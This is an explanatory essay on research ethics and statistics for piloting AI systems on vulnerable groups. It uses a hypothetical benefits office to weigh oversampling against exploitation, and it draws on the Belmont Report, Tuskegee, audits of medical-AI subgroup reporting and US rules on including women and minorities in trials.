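# Testing AI on vulnerable groups: representative pilots and the risk of exploitation

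## The two arguments and the terms they use

A pilot is a trial of a system on real people, limited in time or place, before an organisation decides whether to use it more widely. Hospitals, welfare offices and immigration authorities that pilot artificial intelligence (AI) systems get conflicting advice about whom to include. Many engineers and health researchers want more sick, poor, disabled or minority participants, because a system can fail on the people least represented in its development. Research ethicists, whose field grew out of abuses in medical experiments, warn against concentrating the risks of testing on those same people.

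A hypothetical benefits office with 100,000 claimants wants to pilot an AI tool on 2,000 claims. The tool reads a claimant's letters and forms and suggests to a caseworker whether the evidence is sufficient. About 4% of claimants write in limited English. Proportional sampling, which enrols each group in line with its share of the population, would bring in about 80 of them, too few to measure precisely how often the tool gets their claims wrong. Oversampling, which deliberately enrols more of a small group than its share, might bring in 400. The office faces the same choice over claimants who are deaf or whose carers write for them. All these claimants rely on the office for rent and food, and a bad suggestion could stop their money.

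Amnesty International has accused Britain's Department for Work and Pensions of constantly testing, deploying and withdrawing AI and digital systems, and of causing disabled claimants immense stress by doing so. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) surveys earlier work in the United States, where researchers have tried chatbots with applicants for food benefits and, in a randomised trial, with caseworkers. The chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots' answers were accurate.

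### Shadow tests and live pilots

How much the number matters depends on what the office lets the tool do. In a shadow test, staff record and check the system's outputs, but the outputs do not affect anyone's treatment. Medical researchers often call this a silent trial, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* treats it as a stage between laboratory work and formal clinical evaluation. A British evaluation of software for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began with a silent trial in which radiologists could not see what the software had flagged and the team compared results afterwards. In a live pilot, the outputs affect what happens to people because the caseworker sees the suggestion and may follow it.

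A shadow test makes the dispute much less contentious. The office could run 400 claims from people with limited English through the tool and count the mistakes without stopping anyone's payments. But it would learn nothing about whether busy caseworkers defer to the tool when it is wrong, and it would still feed private letters into new software. The term also covers many different practices. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reported huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and in what they measure.

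### Why leaving people out can harm them

The case for including vulnerable groups in pilots starts from distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the people or conditions with which it is used. This difference can lower the system's accuracy. For example, a tool built on fluent, typed letters will also receive dictated letters and letters in second-language English. Its subgroup error rate, which is how often it is wrong for members of one group, may then be well above its overall error rate. If the group is small, these errors will barely raise the overall rate.

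There is decent evidence of this for language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese requests to chatbots into English at several levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 language models. They graded fluency on a four-point scale for qualities such as organisation, vocabulary and spelling. For the qualities kept in the analysis, each extra point was associated with a reply scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. By the same measure, a model ten times larger scored only about 0.21 points higher. The models answered poorly organised requests with poorly organised text, but mostly did not copy spelling mistakes.

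This result calls for caution because software wrote the clumsy English, the tasks were things like drafting and editing, and another model did the grading, with only moderate agreement with human graders. Results for speech are milder. In *RedVox* (2026), a set of safety and fairness tests, six of eight speech models gave non-native English speakers significantly worse results, but for most models the gap was negligible. So the benefits office cannot know in advance whether its claimants face a serious gap or a trivial one, which is a reason to measure it.

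If a welfare office leaves vulnerable claimants out of a pilot, they meet the tool's errors after launch, when nobody is measuring those errors. If a claimant is wrongly refused and never appeals, the mistake goes unrecorded. Hospitals have more practice at this kind of checking than most welfare offices, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found only limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI models in routine use.

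Herington, Connelly and Illes (2023) added, in *Ethical Imperatives for Working With Diverse Populations in Digital Research*, that digital studies often recruit people who already use the technology, and that those people tend to be white, wealthy, young and healthy. A benefits office that recruits through its website will likewise get the claimants who cope best with websites. The current text of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), the main international code for medical research, tells researchers to weigh the harms of excluding a vulnerable group against the harms of including it.

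### The Belmont Report and its justice principle

The classic source for the opposing worry is the *Belmont Report* (1979), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. A US law created the Commission in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis. The report sets out three principles.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those whose capacity to decide is reduced. In practice it requires informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximizing possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. Researchers apply it by assessing risks and benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits, and researchers apply it when they select participants.

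On the Commission's account, an injustice occurs when someone denies a person a benefit they are entitled to without good reason, or imposes a burden unduly. The Commission listed five familiar rules for sharing things out (equally, or by need, effort, contribution to society or merit) but did not choose among them, which leaves room for disagreement. Sharing the burden equally would suggest 80 claimants with limited English, while sharing by need might support 400 if those claimants most need the tool to work.

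The Commission was firmer about history. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects, while private patients got most of the improved care. From that record it drew two tests:

- The selection test: did researchers choose a group for reasons directly related to the problem they are studying, or because its members were available, in a compromised position or easy to manipulate? The Commission's examples of groups to watch for begin with "welfare patients".
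- The benefit test: is the group likely to be among those who gain from later uses of the research? The Commission raised this for research that public money supports, which would cover most benefits offices.

The Commission added that when research carries risk and offers no treatment, it should enrol less burdened people first, unless it directly concerns the burdened group's own condition. The exception matters for AI pilots because nobody can measure a tool's errors on letters written in a second language by testing it on letters from native speakers. The Commission also saw that researchers can each choose subjects fairly and still produce an unfair pattern overall. If ten departments each had a good reason to enrol disabled claimants, the same few thousand people would go through ten pilots.

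Both sides of the dispute can appeal to the justice principle. Someone left out of testing who then gets a tool that does not work for them has arguably lost a benefit without good reason. But the Commission gave much less attention to the half of its definition that covers lost benefits. Findley, Ghosn and Lowe (2024), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, criticised the report for stressing the over-representation of vulnerable groups at the expense of their under-representation.

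Oversampling can pass the selection test and fail the benefit test. Suppose the office enrols 400 claimants with limited English because it does not know the tool's error rate for them. This passes the selection test, since the reason for choosing them comes from the problem being studied. Suppose the office then uses the improved tool mainly to pick out claims for fraud investigation, and investigates those claimants more often than before. This fails the benefit test, because they helped to make the tool accurate and got more scrutiny in return. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, described a similar case, in which research teams seek images from racial minorities to reduce bias in image recognition, and minority communities then suffer when the better systems are used for predictive policing, the use of data to direct police attention. Greater accuracy could still benefit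 the claimants by reducing false accusations, but only if the system would have gone into use anyway.

Whether any of this binds a benefits office depends on whether the law counts its pilot as research. The reasoning holds either way.

### Undue burden, undue inducement and exploitation

People who object to testing on vulnerable groups often run three complaints together, and the remedies differ.

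An undue burden is a share of risk, time, cost or intrusion that a group bears without good reason or without a matching benefit. For example, the burden is undue if the office calls only its deaf claimants to three extra interviews so that staff can check the tool's summaries, and gives them nothing in return.

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads people to misjudge or ignore risks they would otherwise refuse. For example, the office might offer two months' rent to anyone who lets the tool decide their claim with no human check, and a claimant behind on rent might sign without thinking about the consequences of a wrong refusal. The Commission noted that an ordinarily acceptable payment may become undue when the person is especially vulnerable. It distinguished undue inducement from coercion, which is a threat, such as "join or your claim goes to the back of the queue".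 Some bioethicists take a narrower view, that an offer is undue only if it draws people into a risk of serious harm. They would accept a generous fee for a harmless task, however poor the person who takes it.

Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives drug tests on poor people in developing countries as a possible example, and explains that exploitation can leave both sides better off. A software firm might pay claimants a small sum for recordings of their phone calls, then sell the collection for a very large one. The claimants would have agreed to the deal, gained a little and come to no harm, but many people would still call it unfair. Philosophers disagree about whether the unfairness lies in how the gains are split, in how the parties reached the deal, or both.

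Higher pay is a remedy for exploitation but may cause undue inducement, so an organisation that worries only about inducement will tend to underpay poor participants.

### Vulnerability in groups and in situations

The term "vulnerable group" usually means people whose illness, poverty, age, legal status or dependence on a service makes it harder for them to refuse, or easier for others to harm them. Regulators mostly work from lists of such groups. Findley and colleagues read 355 official documents from 107 countries and counted 68 categories. The documents rarely listed displaced or trafficked people but often listed pregnant women, although pregnancy has little bearing on, say, a survey about voting.

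Findley and colleagues prefer to separate inherent vulnerability, such as a cognitive impairment, from situational vulnerability, such as living under political repression, and from vulnerability that the research itself creates. The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* recounts her example of a woman who is not vulnerable as such but becomes so in a country that limits her reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and cannot read. On this view every claimant in the benefits office is vulnerable in one respect, because the organisation asking for their cooperation also pays their rent. Claimants with limited English gain another layer when they receive a letter with a deadline.

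A pilot can also add a layer of vulnerability. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) examines a journalist's request to use face and emotion recognition to count the children in commercial family videos on YouTube, as evidence for stricter rules. To protect the children from exposure, the researchers would have had to find them, extract their faces and label their moods. A benefits office creates a similar risk when it builds a file of its disabled claimants to test a tool for fairness.

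The sharpest objection is that calling a group vulnerable treats its members as alike and suggests that others should decide for them. The label can also lead to their exclusion from research. Findley and colleagues link lists of vulnerable groups to risk-averse decisions to exclude whole groups, and *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* examines one case, the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research in poorer countries. This is a good objection to using the label as a reason to turn people away, but a weaker one to using it as a prompt to ask what makes refusal hard or harm likely in a given pilot.

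### Four questions for any pilot

In medicine, such questions usually go to ethics review, in which an independent committee must approve a study before anyone enrols. This review is less common in AI research. McKee used a language model to read the papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected data from people, about 26% reported independent review, though some of the others may have been reviewed without mentioning it. Whether or not a committee reviews a study, four questions cover most of the requirements in the two arguments.

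1. Why these people? The reason should come from the problem under study. The World Medical Association allows research on especially vulnerable people only when researchers cannot do it with a less vulnerable group, or when leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen their disadvantage.

2. What do they stand to gain? The Association also requires that the research respond to the group's own needs and that the group stand to benefit from the results. A payment is a gain, but it does not settle whether the finished system will serve them.

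3. Could they refuse? Refusal must not cost a patient the standard of care: the treatment or service that people would receive without the pilot, or that they ought to receive. Where the person depends on the researcher, the Association wants someone independent to ask for consent. In the benefits office that rules out the caseworker who decides the claim.

4. What would a bad result change? Under the Declaration, once the risks outweigh the potential benefits, researchers must decide whether to continue, modify or stop. Governments do sometimes drop AI projects. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes. That alone does not show that errors affecting claimants were the reason. A stronger sign is a limit that the office writes down before the pilot begins, for instance that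 claims in limited English stay with human caseworkers if the tool wrongly rejects more than a stated share of them. Without one, the office can record a high error rate for the 400 and launch anyway.

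## What oversampling gains and what it costs

Oversampling tells an organisation more about a small group, but in a live pilot it also exposes more of that group to the system's mistakes. The imaginary benefits office can again illustrate the size of both effects, using invented figures. It runs a live pilot of its tool on 2,000 claimants, and 5% of all its claimants write in limited English. The tool makes a serious error, meaning a wrong suggestion that stops someone's money, on 4% of claims from fluent writers and 8% of claims from people with limited English. The office is running the pilot to find out these error rates.

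### Measuring the gap

Proportional sampling brings in 100 claimants with limited English, and the tool gets about 8 of their claims seriously wrong. Another 100 claimants might have produced 5 errors, or 12. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% margin of error. For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ people, it is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.08$ and $n = 100$, the margin is 5.3 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 13%. If the office enrols 500 people from the group, and 1,500 others to keep the pilot at 2,000, the margin falls to 2.4 points.

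The formula is rough when errors are few. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use this kind of approximation only when each group contains at least 30 people with each outcome, and otherwise use a Bayesian method. The 40 errors expected among 500 people meet that threshold, but eight errors are well below it.

To check whether the two groups differ at all, the office can use a two-proportion z-test:

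$$z = \frac{\hat p_1-\hat p_2}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the error rates observed in the two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and $\bar p$ is the error rate for everyone in the pilot. The office declares a gap if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If there were no gap, the office would still declare one about 5% of the time.

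The chance that the test detects a real gap is its power, roughly

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{|p_1-p_2| - 1.96\,SE_0}{SE_1}\right), \qquad SE_1=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates, $SE_0$ is the denominator of the z-test at those rates, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. With 100 people from the small group, in percentage points, this gives (4.00 − 4.03) / 2.75, which is almost zero, so the power is about 50%. With 500 it gives (4.00 − 2.21) / 1.31, or about 1.37, and the power is about 91%. Under proportional sampling, then, the office has an even chance of missing that its tool fails one group twice as often as everyone else.

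| Limited-English claimants among the 2,000 | Margin on their error rate (points) | Chance of detecting the gap | Expected serious errors among them | Standard error of the overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 50% | 8 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 3.4 | 76% | 20 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 91% | 40 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 97% | 80 | 0.59 |

The gain in power shrinks quickly as the sample grows. Going from 100 to 250 people adds 26 points of power and 12 errors, while going from 500 to 1,000 adds about 6 points and 40 errors.

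### Recovering the overall rate

One worry about oversampling is that it distorts the headline figure. It does if the office simply averages: the pilot with 500 limited-English claimants would produce 100 errors in 2,000 claims, or 5%, because a group that makes up 5% of claimants now makes up 25% of participants. The remedy is reweighting, which multiplies each group's error rate by its share of the population:

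$$0.95 \times 4\% + 0.05 \times 8\% = 4.2\%$$

This is the same as counting each fluent writer as 1.27 people and each person with limited English as 0.2. The estimate becomes slightly less certain because the pilot includes fewer fluent writers. Its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) rises from about 0.45 to 0.48 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{\sum_g W_g^2\,p_g(1-p_g)/n_g}$, where $W_g$ is each group's share of the population.

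The overall error rate is also a poor guide to the error rate in the small group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the worst subgroup result that an average can hide. With the office's numbers, an overall error rate of 4.2% could mean a rate of 84% among limited-English claimants, if every error fell on them.

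### What a clean result allows

Suppose the office also looks for a rarer and worse error, such as the tool inventing evidence of fraud, and finds none among the 100 claimants. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate could therefore still be about 3% if the office finds no errors in 100 people, or about 0.6% if it finds none in 500.

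### Counting the errors

Oversampling raises the expected number of serious errors among limited-English claimants from 8 to 40. The expected number among fluent writers falls from 76 to 60 because fewer of them take part, so the total rises by only 16. Half of the 32 extra errors among limited-English claimants are therefore shifted from fluent writers, and the other half are additional.

If caseworkers working alone, the standard of care here, get 5% of limited-English claims seriously wrong, they would have made 25 errors on the same claims, so the pilot's 40 errors are a net increase of 15. An office that doesn't know its own staff's error rate can't tell how much harm its pilot is adding.

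The office then launches the tool to one million people, 50,000 of whom have limited English. A gap of 4 points means 2,000 extra errors in that group. Oversampling raises the chance of finding the gap by about 41 points, so on average it prevents roughly 800 of those errors, while causing 32 extra errors in the pilot. This 25-to-1 ratio assumes that the office always fixes a gap it finds and launches the tool unchanged when it finds none. If the office acted on a bad result only one time in 25, oversampling would prevent only about as many errors as it causes.

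Oversampling can also cause more errors than it prevents when the launch is small. In a launch to 20,000 people, 1,000 of them in the group, the gap would cause 40 extra errors in all. Oversampling would prevent fewer than 20 of these on average, and cause 32.

### When the trade is defensible

Adding up errors treats the claimants in the pilot and the claimants after launch as the same people. Some will be, but a woman who loses her rent money in March does not get it back when the tool improves in September. The comparison justifies asking more of a small group only under three conditions.

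Under the Belmont Report's benefit test, oversampling a group is justified only if the system will be used for that group. The pilot can help avoid the 2,000 errors only if the tool will handle those 50,000 claims. If the office already plans to leave those claims to human caseworkers, it has no reason to test the tool on these claimants.

The office also needs the time and authority to change the launch in response to the finding, by repairing the tool, excluding the group from it or abandoning it.

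The third condition is that no safer test would show the same thing. Organisations can skip this one most easily, since a live pilot is often simpler to arrange than a careful study of old files. Even when all three conditions hold, claimants must still be able to refuse.

### Making the test safer

The office could begin by running the tool on 500 old claims from people with limited English and comparing its suggestions with the final decisions, including any appeals. It could then run a shadow test on new claims. Both tests give the same margins of error as a live pilot of the same size without putting anyone's payments at risk, but a shadow test can miss errors that appear later, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare-check algorithm.

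If a live pilot is still necessary, the office can enrol people in small stages. It might start with 50 limited-English claimants and pause if 8 or more of their claims go seriously wrong. If the true error rate were 8%, as the office feared, the chance of a pause would be only about 4%. If the rate were 20%, the chance would be about 81%, and the pause would come after about 10 errors instead of the 100 expected in a full group of 500.

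Repeated checks need their own statistical method, because each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm and pushes the overall rate above the 5% of an ordinary test. Holmes and Walker (2026) address this in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*. At each step, their procedure estimates the probability that an ordinary test would find an effect at the planned full sample size, assuming no effect in the data still to come. Investigators stop once that probability passes a threshold. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses step-by-step testing to check whether a gap between groups exceeds a stated tolerance, instead of whether it is exactly zero. That suits the office, which has little reason to stop over a gap of a tenth of a point.

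A stopping rule for the whole pilot can miss serious harm to the small group. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated an experiment with 2,000 participants and one safety check at the halfway point. The treatment harmed a minority and had no effect on everyone else. When the minority made up 10% of participants, a standard stopping test halted the experiment less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was large, because the unharmed majority diluted it. The remedy is to test the harmed group separately. The paper also presents a method for estimating who is being harmed when investigators don't know the group in advance. The office already knows which group to watch, so it can set a separate limit for limited-English claims. If the tool breaches that limit, those claims go back to caseworkers while the rest of the pilot continues.

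Researchers can also delay oversampling until early results show it is needed. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, describe adaptive designs, in which researchers change a trial as results arrive, following rules set beforehand. They think such designs can be more efficient and more ethical than fixed ones, but warn of extra costs, harder analysis and new ethical problems. The office could enrol 100 claimants and expand to 500 only if the first results were inconclusive.

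### Data for training and data for testing

The points above are about measurement. Developers also want data from small groups for training, but the evidence for recruiting them for that purpose is more mixed.

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) models a group's error as the sum of a part that shrinks with more data from that group, a part that shrinks with more data from any group, and a constant that no amount of data removes. The training mix that minimises average error across the population then gives each group a share proportional to $(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$, where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population, $\sigma_g$ reflects how much its error depends on its own data, and $p$ is how fast that part of the error shrinks as the group's data grows. If the groups differ only in size, the best mix over-represents the small ones, even when the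 only goal is to reduce average error. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the best share is about 19% if $p = 1$ and 12% if $p = 0.5$. But most of the paper's estimates of $p$ from real data were about 0.2 or lower, which brings the best share closer to 5%.

They also tested whether a small first sample could guide later collection. They took 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, estimated the curves and used them to choose the mix for a larger set. This mix did better for the worse-served genre than equal or population shares. But the advice was unstable. Across ten random first samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% at the largest size.

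*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the instability. The researchers retrained models on data containing from 0% to 100% of a given group. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it was trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it was trained on none from that source. The effect of changing a group's share of the data depended on how far apart the original model placed the two groups in its internal representation. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or X-ray view raised accuracy by about 3 points. They caution that their categories were coarse, and that others could misuse the result to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

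Exact balance may also be unnecessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 mixes of four subgroups for each of four image and text datasets. Many uneven mixes matched or beat the balanced one.

These findings weaken the case for recruiting vulnerable people to supply training data, since the extra data may not help them, but they don't weaken the case for testing. Alloula and colleagues needed older patients' X-rays to show that the X-ray model worked for that group.

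### What more people cannot fix

If the office scores its tool against caseworkers' past decisions, and caseworkers have wrongly refused many people with limited English, a tool that repeats their mistakes will look accurate. Enrolling 500 claimants would measure more precisely how often the tool agrees with caseworkers, but not how often it is right. Rolf and colleagues make the same point about training data, and add that a group that seems to need far more than its share of data may instead need a better model.

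Small groups also overlap. If one in ten limited-English claimants is deaf, oversampling to 500 includes about 50 deaf claimants, and an 8% error rate among them has a margin of error of 7.5 points. Some combinations are too small to test. If a system refuses 90% of everyone, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group needs at least 35 members before a test can show that it is worse off, even if all its members are refused. Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Twenty separate tests at the 5% significance level will produce one on average even if the tool treats everyone alike.

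A pilot also can't measure conditions that don't exist yet. If the office redesigns its form or the supplier updates the model, the 8% will apply to an earlier system. Only monitoring after launch, with results split by group, will detect the effects of such changes.

### How often medical AI reports subgroup results

Medicine is the easiest field to check, because device approvals and validation studies leave public documents. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial AI products for radiology. In 392 of the studies, the researchers gave patient numbers by sex, age or ethnicity, but in only 77 did they also give the product's results for the same groups. Recent studies were no more likely to include subgroup results than older ones.

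Walston and colleagues judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may also be too small. Researchers can measure how often tuberculosis software misses cases only in patients who have the disease. Walston and colleagues calculated that comparing men and women takes at least 139 such patients of each sex. At a prevalence of 10%, a study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex to include that many.

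Records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, are similarly thin. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found clinical studies for 505 of 903 AI devices. Of those studies, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found performance results reported separately for subgroups for 60 of 691 devices, only 17 of which covered race or ethnicity. The share of devices with such results rose from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of later ones. Where the summaries stated a sample size, the median was 300. A group that makes up 5% of such a sample has 15 people, and by the rule of three, even if the device makes no errors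 on them, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 20%.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that, of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 43.5% came with data on patients' sex and 15.5% with data on race or ethnicity. These data describe who was in the samples, not how well the devices worked for them. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* identified no product approved in Japan with results broken down by age, sex or ethnicity. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of research on seriously ill patients, found that researchers had reported subgroup performance or tried to reduce bias in 8 of 121 studies.

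All these audits rely on public documents, and manufacturers may have run subgroup tests that they never published. If so, patients from small groups took on the burden of testing, but the hospitals buying the products still can't see how well those products work for such patients.

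## Clinical trials: from shielding groups to requiring their inclusion

People in medicine have debated whom to test for much longer than people in the software industry have. In the 1970s, US regulators responded to scandal mainly by keeping vulnerable people out of research, but since 1993 they have mostly pushed researchers to include more of them. They kept many of the older protections, so a company running a drug trial today has to satisfy both sets of rules.

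### The Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study with the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Macon County, Alabama, to record what syphilis does to people who receive no treatment. The researchers enrolled 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free medical examinations, meals and burial insurance. They did not ask for the men's informed consent.

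The Service had previously run a successful programme to find and treat syphilis among Black people in the rural South. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, the Service dropped that programme for lack of money during the Great Depression and replaced it with the study.

By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study was still running in 1972, when the Associated Press published a story about it. At the start of that year, 74 of the untreated men were still alive. An official in the government's venereal disease branch told the reporter that he did not know why his predecessors had decided in 1946 to continue the study, according to WUSF's *50th anniversary* (2022). A government panel then judged the study "ethically unjustified" because its results were meagre compared with the known risks to the men,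 and officials ended it that November.

CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* explains that the researchers recruited men who already had syphilis and, contrary to a common belief, did not infect them. But some women caught the disease from men the researchers had left untreated. In 1974 the government settled a lawsuit for $10 million. The settlement gave $37,500 to each surviving man who had entered the study with syphilis and $5,000 to the heirs of each man who had died in the comparison group.

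The study fails every test a reviewer would now apply. Studying syphilis justified enrolling people with the disease, but not enrolling only Black men from one poor county. The men could not benefit, because the research depended on their staying ill. They could not refuse, because they thought they were receiving health care. No result could have stopped the study, because the researchers had set no point at which they would end it and treat the men.

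These men bore the burdens of research and also went without a treatment that other patients were getting. Regulators in the 1970s focused on the first wrong.

### Protection by exclusion

The scandal led Congress to create the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, and new federal rules followed for research on prisoners, children and pregnant women. Drug regulators were already nervous about drugs in pregnancy because thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960.

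Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. In phase 1 they look for a safe dose, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase 2 they look for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 they compare it with the usual treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep women of childbearing potential out of phase 1 and early phase 2 trials. The advice covered even women who were single or used contraception, with an exception for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

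Supporters of excluding women from trials cited the risk to a future child, the threat of lawsuits and the extra cost of recruiting women. Some added that men and women respond to drugs in much the same way. Opponents argued that women could weigh the risks for themselves, and that a company might also face lawsuits for leaving them out. *From Protectionism to Access*, a study of how the policy changed, lists the arguments on both sides.

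The policy meant that researchers often chose doses from data on men. For example, the FDA approved the sleeping pill zolpidem in 1992, but in 2013 it halved the recommended starting dose for women, who clear the drug more slowly than men. Chien and colleagues note that women have markedly more adverse drug reactions than men, and that few trials explore the difference. The 1977 policy cannot explain all of that gap, but it removed women from the trials where researchers would have noticed the difference first.

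By the late 1980s people with AIDS were also campaigning for places in trials, because an experimental drug was often the only treatment available. The FDA withdrew the 1977 policy in 1993 and asked companies to analyse their results by sex. It also said it might refuse to consider an application that did not address relevant subgroups, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication.

### What the 1993 law requires

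The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 went further and made inclusion the default in research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. The current policy implementing the act, NIH's *Revision* (2025), requires researchers to include women and members of racial and ethnic minority groups in all clinical research unless they can show that inclusion would be inappropriate for the participants' health or the purpose of the study. Under the act, researchers also cannot leave these groups out of a clinical trial because of the cost of including them.

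For phase 3 trials, the law requires a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects women or minority groups differently. Researchers' obligations depend on what earlier studies found.

- If earlier studies strongly support an important difference, the trial must be designed around it. If men and women probably respond differently, for instance, researchers must answer the question separately for each sex, with enough participants of each.
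- If earlier studies strongly support the absence of an important difference, researchers don't have to select participants by sex, race or ethnicity, although NIH still encourages them to include and analyse these groups.
- If the evidence points neither way, researchers must enrol enough women and minority participants for a valid analysis, but the trial need not have high statistical power to compare the groups.

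The third rule is broad, but it is weaker than it sounds. NIH defines a valid analysis as an unbiased one, which would give the right answer on average over many trials. A single trial with few Black participants can meet this standard but have a poor chance of detecting that the drug works less well for them, the same problem the benefits office had with its 100 claimants. Congress could have required a good chance of detecting such differences for every group, but trials would then have become several times larger. Even with the weaker rule, a committee on women in research at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expressed concern in 1994 about the cost and feasibility of the new mandates.

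The policy has survived the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes. In July 2025 NIH replaced "sex/gender" with "sex" throughout the policy to comply with an executive order on sex and gender, but told applicants that it "remains substantially unchanged" (NIH, 2025).

NIH (2026) counted about 11 million participants in the clinical research it supported in fiscal 2025, 57.8% of them women. At US sites, 33.6% of participants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, compared with about 42% of the population at the 2020 census. Black participants made up 14.0%, roughly their share of the population, and Hispanic participants made up 12.6%, compared with about 19% of the population.

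These figures are a limited guide to drug trials, because only about 720,000 of the participants, or 6.5%, were in phase 3 trials, and the total includes surveys and other studies that carry little risk and offer no treatment. Researchers also had no usable record of race for 20.7% of US participants, a larger share than any single minority group. The breakdown combines all NIH research, so a surplus of women in one large survey could hide a shortage of women in heart trials.

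### Diversity action plans

The 1993 law does not cover the many trials that companies fund themselves. Congress tried to reach those trials in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The 2022 act requires makers of drugs and medical devices to send the FDA a diversity action plan before a phase 3 or other pivotal trial. The company must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them and explain how it will meet them.

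The requirement has never taken effect. According to AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*, it applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans, and the FDA has not done so.

Congress gave the FDA a year to issue guidance, but the agency missed the deadline (Schneider, 2024, *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*). It published a draft in June 2024. According to the law firm Goodwin (2024), the FDA suggested that companies consider disability, income, pregnancy and where people live, in addition to the categories in the law. The final version was due by 26 June 2025.

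In January 2025, days after President Trump ordered agencies to end diversity programmes, the FDA's draft guidance, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024), disappeared from its website without explanation. Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website* (2025) called such a silent removal highly unusual. DiAngelo's *Status check* (2025) reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then the nominee for health secretary, told senators later that month that he would finalise the guidance. In February, a court ordered the government to restore web pages it had taken down, and the draft's page came back with a disclaimer that attacks "gender ideology" and states that the page "does not reflect reality".

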